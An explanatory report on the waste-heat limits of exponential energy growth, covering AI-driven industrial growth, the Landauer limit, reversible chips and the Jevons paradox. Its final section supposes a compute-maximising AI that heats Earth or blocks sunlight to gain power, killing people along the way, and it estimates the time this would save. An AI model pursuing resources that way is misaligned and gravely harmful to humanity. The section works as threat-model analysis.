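Later estimates used slower growth in energy use. Von Hoerner (1975) and Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2019) estimated that waste heat would not threaten Earth's habitability for humans for hundreds of years. Chaisson (2008) estimated about 10 °C of warming over 350 years if energy trends stayed much the same. That estimate is consistent with energy use growing roughly 2% a year.

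The physicist Tom Murphy has used an annual growth rate of 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. *The Kelvin Limit* cites his estimate that at this rate Earth would give off as much energy as the Sun in 3410. The oceans would be gone long before that. The figure is absurd as a forecast, but it shows that even modest growth in energy use cannot continue on Earth for another thousand years or so.

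Balbi and Lingam calculate that a planet could lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years at 1% growth, counting from the start of industrial growth, around 1800 on Earth. By their formula without feedbacks, 6 °C of warming would take about 970 years, and the 42 °C they associate with a moist greenhouse would take about 1,180 years, so the 1,000-year figure fits the first threshold better.

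Power use has grown faster than 1% a year, so it is already above that curve. At 1% annual growth from today's 20 TW, the same formula gives 6 °C of warming in about 630 years, or about 520 years with feedbacks included.

### Applying AI's growth rate to all energy

Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 67 years is based on growth of 15% a year, a rate they took from data centres. Global data-centre capacity grew by 12.7% a year from 2015 and by 15% a year over the last five years of their series. However, their equation starts from all the energy humanity uses, which is 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. It therefore treats oil for cars and gas for home heating as growing at 15% a year too.

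The paper justifies this by assuming that AI will be the main long-term driver of energy demand. That could eventually be true, but data centres now account for less than 0.3% of energy use and would need decades of 15% annual growth to dominate the total. The paper projects that AI's electricity demand will match the rest of the world's by about 2050, but its own annual growth rates of 15% for AI and 2% for everything else give a date nearer 2056. Matching all other energy use would take until about 2070.

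*The Kelvin Limit* contains the opposite mistake. Rosenthal treats the paper's starting demand of 633 exajoules as the energy for running data centres, and says that building more of them would need extra energy. But that figure already includes the energy for construction and everything else.

The second problem is that the paper starts from 255 K, the temperature of a bare sphere, instead of the real surface temperature of 288 K. Its result is t = k/r, where k is the logarithm of the required growth in power. Starting from 288 K lowers k from 10.0 to 9.3.

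The next table shows how each assumption affects the time until growth reaches lethal power, with r = 0.15 throughout. In the last two rows, only data centres grow at that rate and other energy use grows by 2% a year.

| What grows at 15% | Power to reach | Years |
|---|---|---|
| All energy, as published | 430,000 TW | 67 |
| All energy, starting from 288 K | 220,000 TW | 62 |
| All energy | 7,100 TW (12 °C of warming) | 39 |
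| Data centres only | 7,100 TW (12 °C of warming) | 78 |
| Data centres only | 430,000 TW | 106 |

Replacing the 100 °C limit with 12 °C of warming removes 28 years from the published estimate, and applying AI's growth rate only to data centres adds 39. These corrections largely cancel, so the published estimate happens to be close to the 78 years that data centres would need to reach lethal power. Both figures depend on 15% growth continuing for most of a century.

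The paper also contains a computer simulation, which does let AI and other demand grow at separate rates. In the simulation, energy supply keeps up with demand until the oceans run out of deuterium in 2200. By the paper's formula for cumulative consumption, power use would by then be about 600,000 times the sunlight Earth absorbs. The simulation ignores the effect of waste heat on the economy, so growth continues for more than a century after the heat would have killed the people using the energy.

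### The AI part of a 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu estimate that it will take 6.5 years to reach 1.5 °C of warming, which is far below lethal heat. Almost all of the warming in this estimate is greenhouse warming. In a second scenario, "Accelerationist Runaway", heat from AI shortens the time to four or five years.

The paper gives no power for this case, but its equation implies one. Using up its budget of 1.42 × 10²³ joules in five years instead of 6.5 would take 6.5 × 10²¹ joules a year, or about 200 TW, on top of today's energy imbalance. Using it up in four years would take about 430 TW. AI alone would have to release an average of 10 to 20 times as much heat as all of humanity does now, starting almost immediately.

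Starting from today's data centres, power would have to double every three to four months throughout the period. The IEA expects data-centre electricity use to double once by 2030. The shortened countdown is therefore impossible on any current forecast, and would be very hard to achieve even with the fastest industrial growth anyone has calculated from production data.

The companion paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), describes a general limit on heat release but gives no value for it in watts. It argues that AI would at first save more energy than it used. For example, calculating better routes for the world's large cargo ships would use far less energy than it saved in fuel. Once AI-managed production had grown to about three times today's human-managed production, the heat from computing would start to outweigh the savings. At about ten times, total heat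 would exceed Earth's limit.

Both multiples are illustrations, and the second is much too low for a limit set by waste heat. If tenfold production used ten times today's energy, the 200 TW of heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.3 °C. Burning fossil fuels to supply that energy could do far more damage.

### Robots that build robots

The argument for much faster growth is that AI could free industry from its dependence on human workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, works out how fast an economy could then grow. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots.

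Robots would then be one more product. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing human labor that costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks.

He estimates the growth rate from US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. The calculation has three steps:

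1. Replace human labour in every industry with robots and computer chips, and count these as products that other industries have to make.
2. Put all output back into making more factories, mines, power stations and robots.
3. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when each one has to supply what the others need. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

The resulting economy could make a complete copy of itself roughly every year. Construction time lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would not change much, because they make up a small share of total output. If owners reinvested only half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

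Growth would start more slowly, since today's factories mostly make things for people and few of them make robots. Binder's model has electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. If total energy use followed the same path and then settled into one of his steady rates, the time from the arrival of AGI to lethal power would be:

| Growth after AGI | Years to 7,100 TW | Years to 21,500 TW |
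|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year from the start | 8.5 | 10 |
| Slow start, then doubling every year | 12.5 | 14 |
| Slow start, then every 20 months | 17 | 19.5 |
| Slow start, then every two years | 19 | 22 |

This is the strongest basis for expecting lethal waste heat within a human lifetime, because it uses data on how industries produce things, whereas Nachtrieb and Smith extend a trend in one small industry. But the input-output tables can only be used to estimate the fastest growth physically possible with given methods, not how likely anyone is to build such an economy or how long it would keep growing.

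The calculation is especially weak on energy supply when extended to 7,100 TW, about 350 times today's energy use, because Binder assumes no new technology. If energy use doubled every year and came from fossil fuel, proven reserves would run out when power reached about 900 TW. Solar panels on land could not supply 7,100 TW either, so the economy would eventually need fusion, breeder reactors or power from space. American industry in 2017 had none of these, so the tables contain no information about how quickly robots could build them.

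Binder expects technology to change completely within a few doublings, as AI minds come to outnumber human ones. That is plausible if AGI exists, and growth might then speed up. The years in the table are therefore less reliable towards the end, where the heat becomes lethal.

### What could slow an industrial explosion

Robot production is growing far more slowly than Binder's scenario requires. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Output cannot rise much above this trend until companies build new factories. High-precision reducers, the gears that let robot joints move accurately, currently limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times present output, which would take about 15 years to reach if production doubled every three years.

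Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. The two estimates describe different conditions, because today's manufacturers have no AGI to put into their robots and much less reason to expand. Epoch AI also expects the limit on humanoids to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Binder adds that a capable AI could manage with simple grippers, which would make precise joints less important. Still, new gear factories take time to build no matter who designs them, so growth seems very likely to be slow for the first few years.

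Raw materials look like a weaker obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, and even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, because he expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one participant suggests making oil from coal or natural gas, which companies already do commercially on a smaller scale. Another objection there is that four hours of battery storage would not make solar power reliable. More batteries would solve that, but growth would be slower.

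A few tasks that only humans can do might limit growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. His reply works well for the growth he has in mind, but twentyfold growth would raise energy use to only 400 TW. Energy use could reach 7,100 TW without more workers only if humans were needed for no more than about one task in 350.

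Demand may also level off before power use reaches lethal levels. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At today's energy use per unit of output, a tenfold increase would bring power use to only about 200 TW. Energy use in many rich countries has barely grown for two decades, even though their economies have kept growing. People could want mansions and round-the-clock personal care, as Binder suggests, but they seem unlikely to want another 35-fold increase after that.

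Most of the growth towards lethal heat would therefore have to serve some purpose other than human comfort. Binder's main candidate is competition. Countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. Demand for machines that build weapons or more machines has no natural limit, so the experience of rich countries is a poor guide to it.

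Economists expect much less growth. *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the first part of Binder's series, contrasts their usual forecast of a few percentage points at best with the far more radical expectations of people closer to AI development. Elsewhere, Binder complains that most economists avoid the question by denying that AI will become so capable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI had advanced rapidly and robots could do every task in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for US economic growth was 3.5% a year in this scenario, against 2.5% without the supposition. If world energy use grew by 3.5% a year, it would reach lethal power in 170 to 200 years.

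The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Binder tracks physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines made everything. Physical output could then grow much faster than GDP. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3.5% and 100% a year. The economists presumably expect slow adoption, regulation and scarce human skills to limit growth for longer than Binder does. Neither side can test its view against a fully automated economy, because none exists.

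Governments could also forbid the growth. Binder thinks a complete stop would be very hard to enforce, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, lists among his main arguments that holding growth low would be unstable. Waste heat makes restraint harder in one respect, because the country that runs the machines keeps all the output while the whole world shares the warming.

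On the other hand, governments would have a stronger reason to act once the heat itself became dangerous. How much time they would have depends on the growth rate. While power grows exponentially, surface warming grows at the same rate. At 2.3% annual growth, warming from waste heat would take about 140 years to rise from 0.5 °C to 12 °C. If power doubled every year, it would take less than five years. At 0.5 °C of warming, power would already be about 1,800 TW, only two doublings below 7,100 TW.

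### What an exponential curve can show

These calculations assume that growth will continue at a constant rate, which past data support only weakly. Five years of growth at 15% a year amount to about one doubling. Nachtrieb and Smith's limit is more than 14 doublings away if all energy use grows at that rate, and nearly 23 away if only data centres' use does. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 13% a year, so 15% is reasonable for the next doubling, but the forecast provides hardly any evidence about the tenth.

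A short record can also fit several kinds of growth. World energy use rose by about 0.34 TW, or 1.7%, in 2025. It would reach 7,100 TW in about 350 years if it kept growing by 1.7% a year, but in about 21,000 years if it kept growing by 0.34 TW a year. Nobody could tell these two paths apart from one year's data, and even after a decade they would differ by less than 2%.

The 67-year formula leaves out several factors that could slow or reverse growth in energy use. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that growth might level off or follow a slower pattern, and that a collapse short of extinction could cut energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow AI in particular. Higher electricity prices would make AI services less profitable, and developers could run out of high-quality human text by 2032. Companies are also shifting from training models to running them, which takes less power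 per task. More efficient chips might also reduce energy use, although cheaper computing can increase demand.

Energy use on Earth cannot grow by 2% a year for another thousand years, whatever the energy source and even if the climate estimates are badly wrong. At that rate, a tenfold error in the lethal power would move the date it is reached by only 115 years. The calculation does not show whether heat, a shortage of fuel, a lack of demand or a deliberate choice would end the growth.

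World electricity generation would be a better early sign of the faster scenarios than the growth of data centres, because data centres use so little of the world's energy. In Binder's model, generation doubles within about four years of AGI, which means it grows by roughly 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. A change that large would show up in yearly statistics while energy use was still seven or eight doublings below lethal power.

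## Whether more efficient computing would reduce the heat

Today's AI hardware releases four to five million times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for the same calculations on an ordinary computer. Closing that gap would eliminate almost all the heat from computing if demand for computing stayed fixed, but would not reduce it at all if an AI used all the power it could get. So far, demand for AI computing has grown faster than efficiency. More efficient chips would also not reduce the heat from smelters, vehicles and factories.

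### The least heat per erased bit

A bit is a single 0 or 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, now called the Landauer limit. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics in four steps:

1. Before erasure, the bit could equally well be 0 or 1. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin).
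2. After erasure, the bit is certainly 0, and its entropy is zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T of entropy to the surroundings, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 K (27 °C), the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Cooling the computer to 4 K lowers the limit by a factor of 75, but even a perfect refrigerator releases 75 joules into a room at 300 K for each joule it removes from the computer. The minimum heat released into the room is therefore unchanged.

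### How far today's chips are from the limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, converts the Landauer limit into a ceiling on the efficiency of AI chips. It counts floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits. The note assumes ten, to allow for a few more erased in intermediate steps. At roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

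Forethought estimates that early 2025 hardware performs about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology allows only about a 200-fold improvement.

The starting figure is still about right for 2026 hardware. According to NVIDIA, a 100 MW site with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips can perform 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. It can perform twice as many with 4-bit numbers, but each operation would erase about half as many bits, so the distance from the ceiling is about the same. These are peak rates, and real programs usually run more slowly.

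The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and reaching the efficiency ceiling would take about 45.

Ordinary chips would probably reach their limit well below 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers contains 64 AND gates and dozens of adders, nearly all of which discard information. If each operation erased 300 bits instead of ten, the limit would fall to about 10¹⁸.

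Random thermal motion also causes errors by flipping bits. If an energy barrier E protects a bit, the chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. For a barrier equal to the Landauer limit, that chance is one half. Reducing it to one in 10²⁰ requires a barrier of 46kT, about 66 times the limit, and an ordinary chip releases that energy as heat whenever the bit changes.

### Computing without erasing

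The Landauer limit applies only to lost information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if every output corresponds to exactly one input. A computer built this way never has to discard a bit during a calculation, but its memory fills up with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the design was meant to avoid.

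Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973, as Works in Progress recounts. The computer follows three steps:

1. It runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. It runs the calculation backwards, which undoes each intermediate result and returns the working memory to its original state.

A reversible computer can finish a calculation with only the input and the answer left in memory. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that generating a chatbot's reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations. If each operation on a conventional computer erases ten bits, that makes 10¹⁵ erasures. A 300-word reply contains only about 15,000 bits, so a reversible computer that eventually erased only the reply could in principle erase tens of billions of times fewer bits.

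Bennett's method at least doubles the number of steps, and the computer must store the intermediate results until it has undone them. It can save memory by undoing the calculation in stages, but then it has to repeat some steps.

Even a reversible computer would have to release some heat to correct errors, because correcting an error requires erasing the information about which bit went wrong. If one operation in a billion failed, this erasure would use at least a thirty-millionth of the Landauer limit per operation. The circuits that find and repair the errors would use far more energy.

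### Circuits that recycle their charge

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a tiny capacitor, and its power supply applies the full voltage at once. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V this way turns ½CV² of energy into heat, however good the switch is. Discharging it turns the same amount into heat.

An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later returns the charge to the power supply. If the voltage rises over a time T through a switch of resistance R, the current is CV/T. Heat is current squared times resistance times time, so the loss is:

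(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

This is 2RC/T of the loss in an ordinary circuit. If T is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy, and doubling T halves the loss.

Adiabatic circuits also have to be reversible to get the full benefit. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that charge can flow back to the supply only if the circuit undoes the calculation that put it there. Erasing a bit wastes all the energy stored in its charge, which in today's chips is about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible design can therefore save energy long before chips get near that limit.

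Thornton adds two terms to the formula, one for a fixed loss in each cycle and one for a leakage current that wastes more energy the longer the cycle lasts. Because of the leakage, running more slowly reduces the heat per operation only up to a point, and slowing down further increases it.

The usual way to make up for the lost speed is to use more chips. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work for half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising use for this approach, because AI developers already split calculations across many chips.

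Cutting the heat a thousandfold only by running chips more slowly would take a thousand times as many chips, and making them would release heat. Most adiabatic designs also use two wires for every signal, which roughly doubles the number of components. Thornton thinks the technique is unlikely to suit general-purpose processors and is better suited to repetitive arithmetic.

### What working hardware has achieved

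Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation when the company tested it in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a recovery factor for each of two parts of the chip. This factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used. The adder's factor was 1.41, which matches the saving of about 30%.

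In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial of Eindhoven University of Technology simulated similar circuits in a newer manufacturing process. Their gates used up to about five times less energy than conventional ones, at reduced speeds and higher voltages. They also found some energy losses that running the gates more slowly does not remove. Vaire's stated goal, according to eeNews Europe, is an AI processor almost 4,000 times more efficient than today's, far beyond either result.

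| Circuit | Type of evidence | Improvement in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ice River, adder | Measured | 1.41 times |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | Measured | 1.77 times |
| Ice River, before testing | Simulated | 2 times |
| Eindhoven gates | Simulated | Up to about 5 times |
| Vaire's future AI processor | Company goal | Almost 4,000 times |

The adder is the most relevant of the measured results because it performs a calculation, while the capacitors only store charge. Kahn (2025) reported a higher saving of 50% in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, published by Fortune in May 2025, and attributed the figure to the company's own initial tests. That figure matches the simulated factor of two, but later measurements showed smaller savings.

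Vaire deliberately kept Ice River's logic simple. The company's second chip is meant to be competitive in speed and size as well as energy use, Earley told eeNews Europe. In November 2026, Vaire's website listed no results from that chip. The company says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years.

The field's history gives little support for that schedule. According to DeBenedictis (2026) in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. He blames the inductors that store the recycled energy between steps, because they lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors, which have to be kept very cold. A single layer of them could supply a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but an AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds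 of layers.

DeBenedictis also told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip. But Ice River's efficiency gain, a factor of 1.41, is half a doubling, and today's AI hardware is about 22 doublings below Forethought's ceiling.

### A fixed amount of computing or a fixed amount of power

The heat from computing equals operations per second divided by operations per joule. If efficiency improves a millionfold, heat falls only if operations per second grow less than a millionfold.

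If computing became a million times more efficient and the world used no more of it than in 2025, data centres would need only 55 kilowatts, about as much as 20 electric kettles, instead of the 0.055 TW they averaged that year. An amount of computing that would take 7,100 TW with today's chips would need about 7 GW, less than the planned Stratos campus in Utah.

Suppose an AI always used all the power it could get, and had 7,100 TW. With today's chips, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations a second. Making the chips a million times more efficient would raise that to 5 × 10³⁴, but the planet would still receive 7,100 TW of heat.

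People and companies usually fall somewhere between these cases. Economists describe their response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of computing falls in step with the energy it uses and the elasticity stays constant, a millionfold gain in efficiency has these effects:

| Elasticity of demand | Amount of computing | Heat |
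|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | Unchanged | One-millionth |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | One-thousandth |
| 1 | 1 million times | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 million times | 16 times |

If the price elasticity of demand for computing is above 1, greater efficiency increases the total heat. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the same condition for AI, showing that spending on computing rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is greater than 1.

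Measured values lie on both sides of that threshold. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a later study of rented computing. Neither study covered AI, and energy use per operation has never fallen a millionfold in any market, so these estimates cannot be used to predict how the heat would change.

Electricity is also only a small part of the cost of AI computing, as Ostrovsky notes. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost, a chip that used half the power but was otherwise the same would make computing 5% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, demand would rise by about 6%, and the heat would fall by nearly half.

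This argument fails when the power supply limits growth, because a company can use all the power it saves to run more chips. AI companies already face delays in connecting to the grid. NVIDIA advertises Rubin on this basis, promising up to ten times as much AI output per megawatt "within the same power footprint". A customer who buys it for that reason behaves like the AI with a fixed power supply.

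Reversible chips could give their owners a reason to produce more heat. Owners would run the chips slowly if they had plenty of chips and little power, but fast if they had plenty of power and few chips. Doubling the speed of an adiabatic chip roughly quadruples its heat, so Zhu and Zhu are wrong to describe heat as "strictly proportional" to the scale and speed of computing.

### Energy use in data centres so far

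Before the AI boom, efficiency gains slowed the growth in energy use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data-centre workloads grew by 340% while energy use grew by only 20–70%. The energy per workload must have fallen to between 27% and 38% of its earlier level.

Much of that improvement came from changes that can happen only once. Companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres, but Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI developers use such sites from the start. The largest operators have also cut the energy for cooling and other overheads to about a tenth of what the computers use, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). Eliminating these overheads would save only another 9% of the total energy.

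AI computing power has grown faster than efficiency. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the power those chips draw should grow about 1.8 times a year. This is consistent with growth in the power capacity of the largest AI data centre, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

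Rising energy use alone does not prove that efficiency caused it, because AI models also became more capable and people would have wanted more computing even if chips had not improved. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives more direct evidence from Meta, which found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could use far more computing in the same way.

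Zhu and Zhu go further and claim that the Jevons paradox "guarantees" that markets will try to use up whatever energy AI saves. They describe a society that uses all the saved energy for more AI, one that keeps much of the savings to cool the planet, and one that grows until its heat reaches Earth's limit. They give no data to support these illustrative scenarios, and an elasticity of 0.5 would contradict the guarantee.

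Even if efficiency reached Forethought's ceiling, it would delay the rise in heat only for a limited time. If the total amount of AI computing doubled every nine months, as new capacity does now, it would grow more than four-million-fold in about 17 years. Efficiency would have to improve just as fast to keep the heat constant. Once efficiency reached the ceiling, any further growth in ordinary computing would increase the heat in proportion.

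### Heat from everything else

The Landauer limit applies to computing, not to moving or making things. Melting a kilogram of iron takes more than a million joules, however efficient the furnace's computer is. Lorries also need energy to push air aside, and mines need it to crush rock. Better machines can reduce some of this energy use, but many industrial processes have little room to improve. Modern aluminium smelters use only two to three times the minimum energy that the chemistry requires, while AI hardware uses millions of times its minimum.

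Data centres produce less than 0.3% of humanity's waste heat today, so making them more efficient could reduce the total only slightly. Computing's share could be much larger in an economy run by AI, but robots and chips make up only a small part of output in Binder's model. If computing produced 10% of the heat in a 7,100 TW economy, chips that used no energy would reduce the total to about 6,400 TW. An economy that doubled every year would return to 7,100 TW in less than two months.

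If computing produced 90% of the heat, the same chips would cut the total to 710 TW and delay lethal power levels by a little over three years. That delay would also require the AI not to use the saved power for anything else.

Zhu and Zhu suggest judging AI's energy savings in other industries by an "exchange rate", such as ten joules saved for each joule of computing. But the savings cannot exceed the energy those industries use. If AI eliminated all 20 TW of humanity's present energy use, it would offset less than 0.3% of 7,100 TW.

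## Whether a compute-maximising AI would run Earth hot

A compute-maximising AI would gain very little in the long run by overheating Earth, because the Sun gives off more than a billion times the power that overheating would make available. It might still heat the planet to save time. The saving could be from nothing to several years, depending on how much more slowly industry would grow in space than on Earth, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

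### The argument for a hot planet

More computing helps with almost any goal, because an AI could use it to design better machines, predict what its rivals will do or run more copies of itself. If it had plenty of fuel, such as deuterium from the sea, the planet's ability to shed heat would eventually limit how much power the AI could use on Earth. A hotter surface radiates more, so an AI that didn't need a habitable planet could raise the limit by letting the temperature rise.

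Zhu and Zhu come close to this argument with their "accelerationist" path, in which society regards any room left below Earth's heat limit as "wasted compute capacity". Energy use on that path stops rising just short of the limit, because going further would cause ecological collapse. Machines don't need an ecosystem, so an AI with no interest in living things wouldn't have that reason to stop.

### How much power the heat would buy

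By Balbi and Lingam's fourth-power formula, a planet with its surface at 100 °C instead of 15 °C would radiate 2.81 times as much heat. At that temperature, Earth could radiate about 220,000 TW of waste heat in addition to the sunlight it absorbs.

This is 11,000 times as much power as humanity uses now, but less than a billionth of what an AI could collect by surrounding the Sun with solar panels (a Dyson swarm), since the Sun gives off about 380 trillion TW.

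The outgoing-radiation limit would keep the real gain far below 220,000 TW. In three-dimensional climate models, the climate becomes unstable at between about 12,000 TW and more than 25,000 TW. An AI already using 7,100 TW, enough for 12 °C of warming, could therefore double its power only once or perhaps twice before runaway warming began.

A compute-maximising AI could use more power by blocking sunlight than by letting Earth heat up. Reflecting about 6% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would offset 7,100 TW of waste heat. Blocking all of it would allow 120,000 TW at today's average temperature, several times what a hotter surface would allow. People would be no safer, since crops can't grow in the dark, but an AI whose only goal was to use more power on Earth would have little reason to heat the planet instead of blocking sunlight.

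An AI in a hurry could also store heat in the oceans that the planet couldn't radiate in time. Boiling them away over ten years would absorb about 12 million TW, but this could happen only once, and the Sun emits the same total energy in about ten seconds.

### What a hot planet would cost the machines

Heat makes computing less efficient. The Landauer limit rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so it would be 30% higher at 100 °C than at 15 °C. This increase would hardly matter to today's chips, which release millions of times more heat than the limit requires.

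Heat would become a problem for ordinary chips much sooner. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), modern chips slow themselves down at about 83–85 °C, so the liquid cooling them can't be hotter than perhaps 40–60 °C. If the surroundings were at 100 °C, the AI would have to refrigerate its chips. Pumping heat from coolant at 50 °C into air at 100 °C takes at least 0.15 joules of work for each joule removed, and real refrigerators typically need two or three times that minimum. An advanced AI could avoid some of this work by designing chips that tolerate higher temperatures.

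Power stations would also be less efficient on a hotter Earth, because a heat engine needs somewhere cooler to send its heat. An engine whose hot side is at 325 °C, roughly the temperature of the water in the most common type of nuclear reactor today, can turn at most 52% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 15 °C, and at most 38% when they are at 100 °C. Reactors that run hotter would lose less efficiency.

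Together, the weaker engine and an ideal refrigerator would cut the computing done per joule of heat by 37%. If the planet could shed 220,000 TW at 100 °C, that power would do as much computing as 140,000 TW on a cool Earth. The AI would still do more computing than if it kept Earth cool, so these losses don't refute the argument for a hot planet. The outgoing-radiation limit weakens that argument much more.

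Besides lowering efficiency, running Earth at 100 °C would deprive the AI of the planet's best coolant and expose outdoor machines to wet, corrosive air at twice today's pressure. If the heat lasted long enough to melt the ice sheets, rising seas would flood coastal factories.

Warming the whole ocean by 1 °C would absorb 21,500 TW for eight years. An AI that needed a lot of power for only a decade might therefore try to heat the deep water and keep the surface cool. If the water warmed by 10 °C passing through the machines, the AI would have to move about 500 million cubic metres a second, over 400 times the flow of all the world's rivers. Warm water also rises, so much of the heat would return to the surface.

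Few of these drawbacks would deter an AI from warming Earth by 12 °C. The average surface temperature would then be 27 °C, and ordinary liquid cooling would still work in most places. The ideal efficiency of the 325 °C engine would fall only from 52% to 50%. The heat would kill people long before it seriously impaired the machines.

### How much time staying on Earth would save

The Sun offers far more power than a hot Earth, so the AI's choice depends mainly on how much time running Earth hot would save. In an online discussion of boiling oceans, one participant argues that boiling them makes sense for a technologically mature civilisation that wants to expand as fast as possible. The participant guesses that this would save less than several years, with a median of several days, but also finds a few months plausible. The guess depends on how quickly the AI could build industry in space,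 and the participant gives no calculation for it.

A simple model shows what such a guess assumes. Suppose that industry on Earth has reached 600 TW, enough to warm the planet by about 1 °C. The AI can start sending its output into space now, or it can let industry on Earth double n more times first. If it waits, it will start with 2ⁿ times as much industry, which saves n doublings in space. But the waiting takes n doublings on Earth. So:

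time saved = n × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

Five doublings would raise power use on Earth from 600 TW to about 19,000 TW, within the range where a runaway greenhouse effect begins in climate models. The table gives the time saved for n = 5.

| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | Time saved by heating Earth first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | None |
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
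| 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1 week | 8 days | 5 days |
| 2 years | 1 year | None (a delay of 5 years) |

A saving of several days therefore means that industry doubles almost as fast in space as on Earth, taking about a day longer per doubling. That might be true of a mature civilisation whose machines can copy themselves anywhere. It would be a bold assumption about the first few years after robots began to build robots, when all the mines and factories would still be on Earth. A saving of several years seems quite possible at that stage.

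Forethought estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces 3–5 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Factories in space wouldn't be constrained by Earth's heat limit. But an industry there would need ways to mine and refine metal without air, water or a nearby supplier of spare parts.

Few published estimates exist of how fast a compute-maximising AI could expand its energy use. According to a reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter, *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes building a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury in about three decades. Going from humanity's current 20 TW to the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings, or one every eight months for 30 years.

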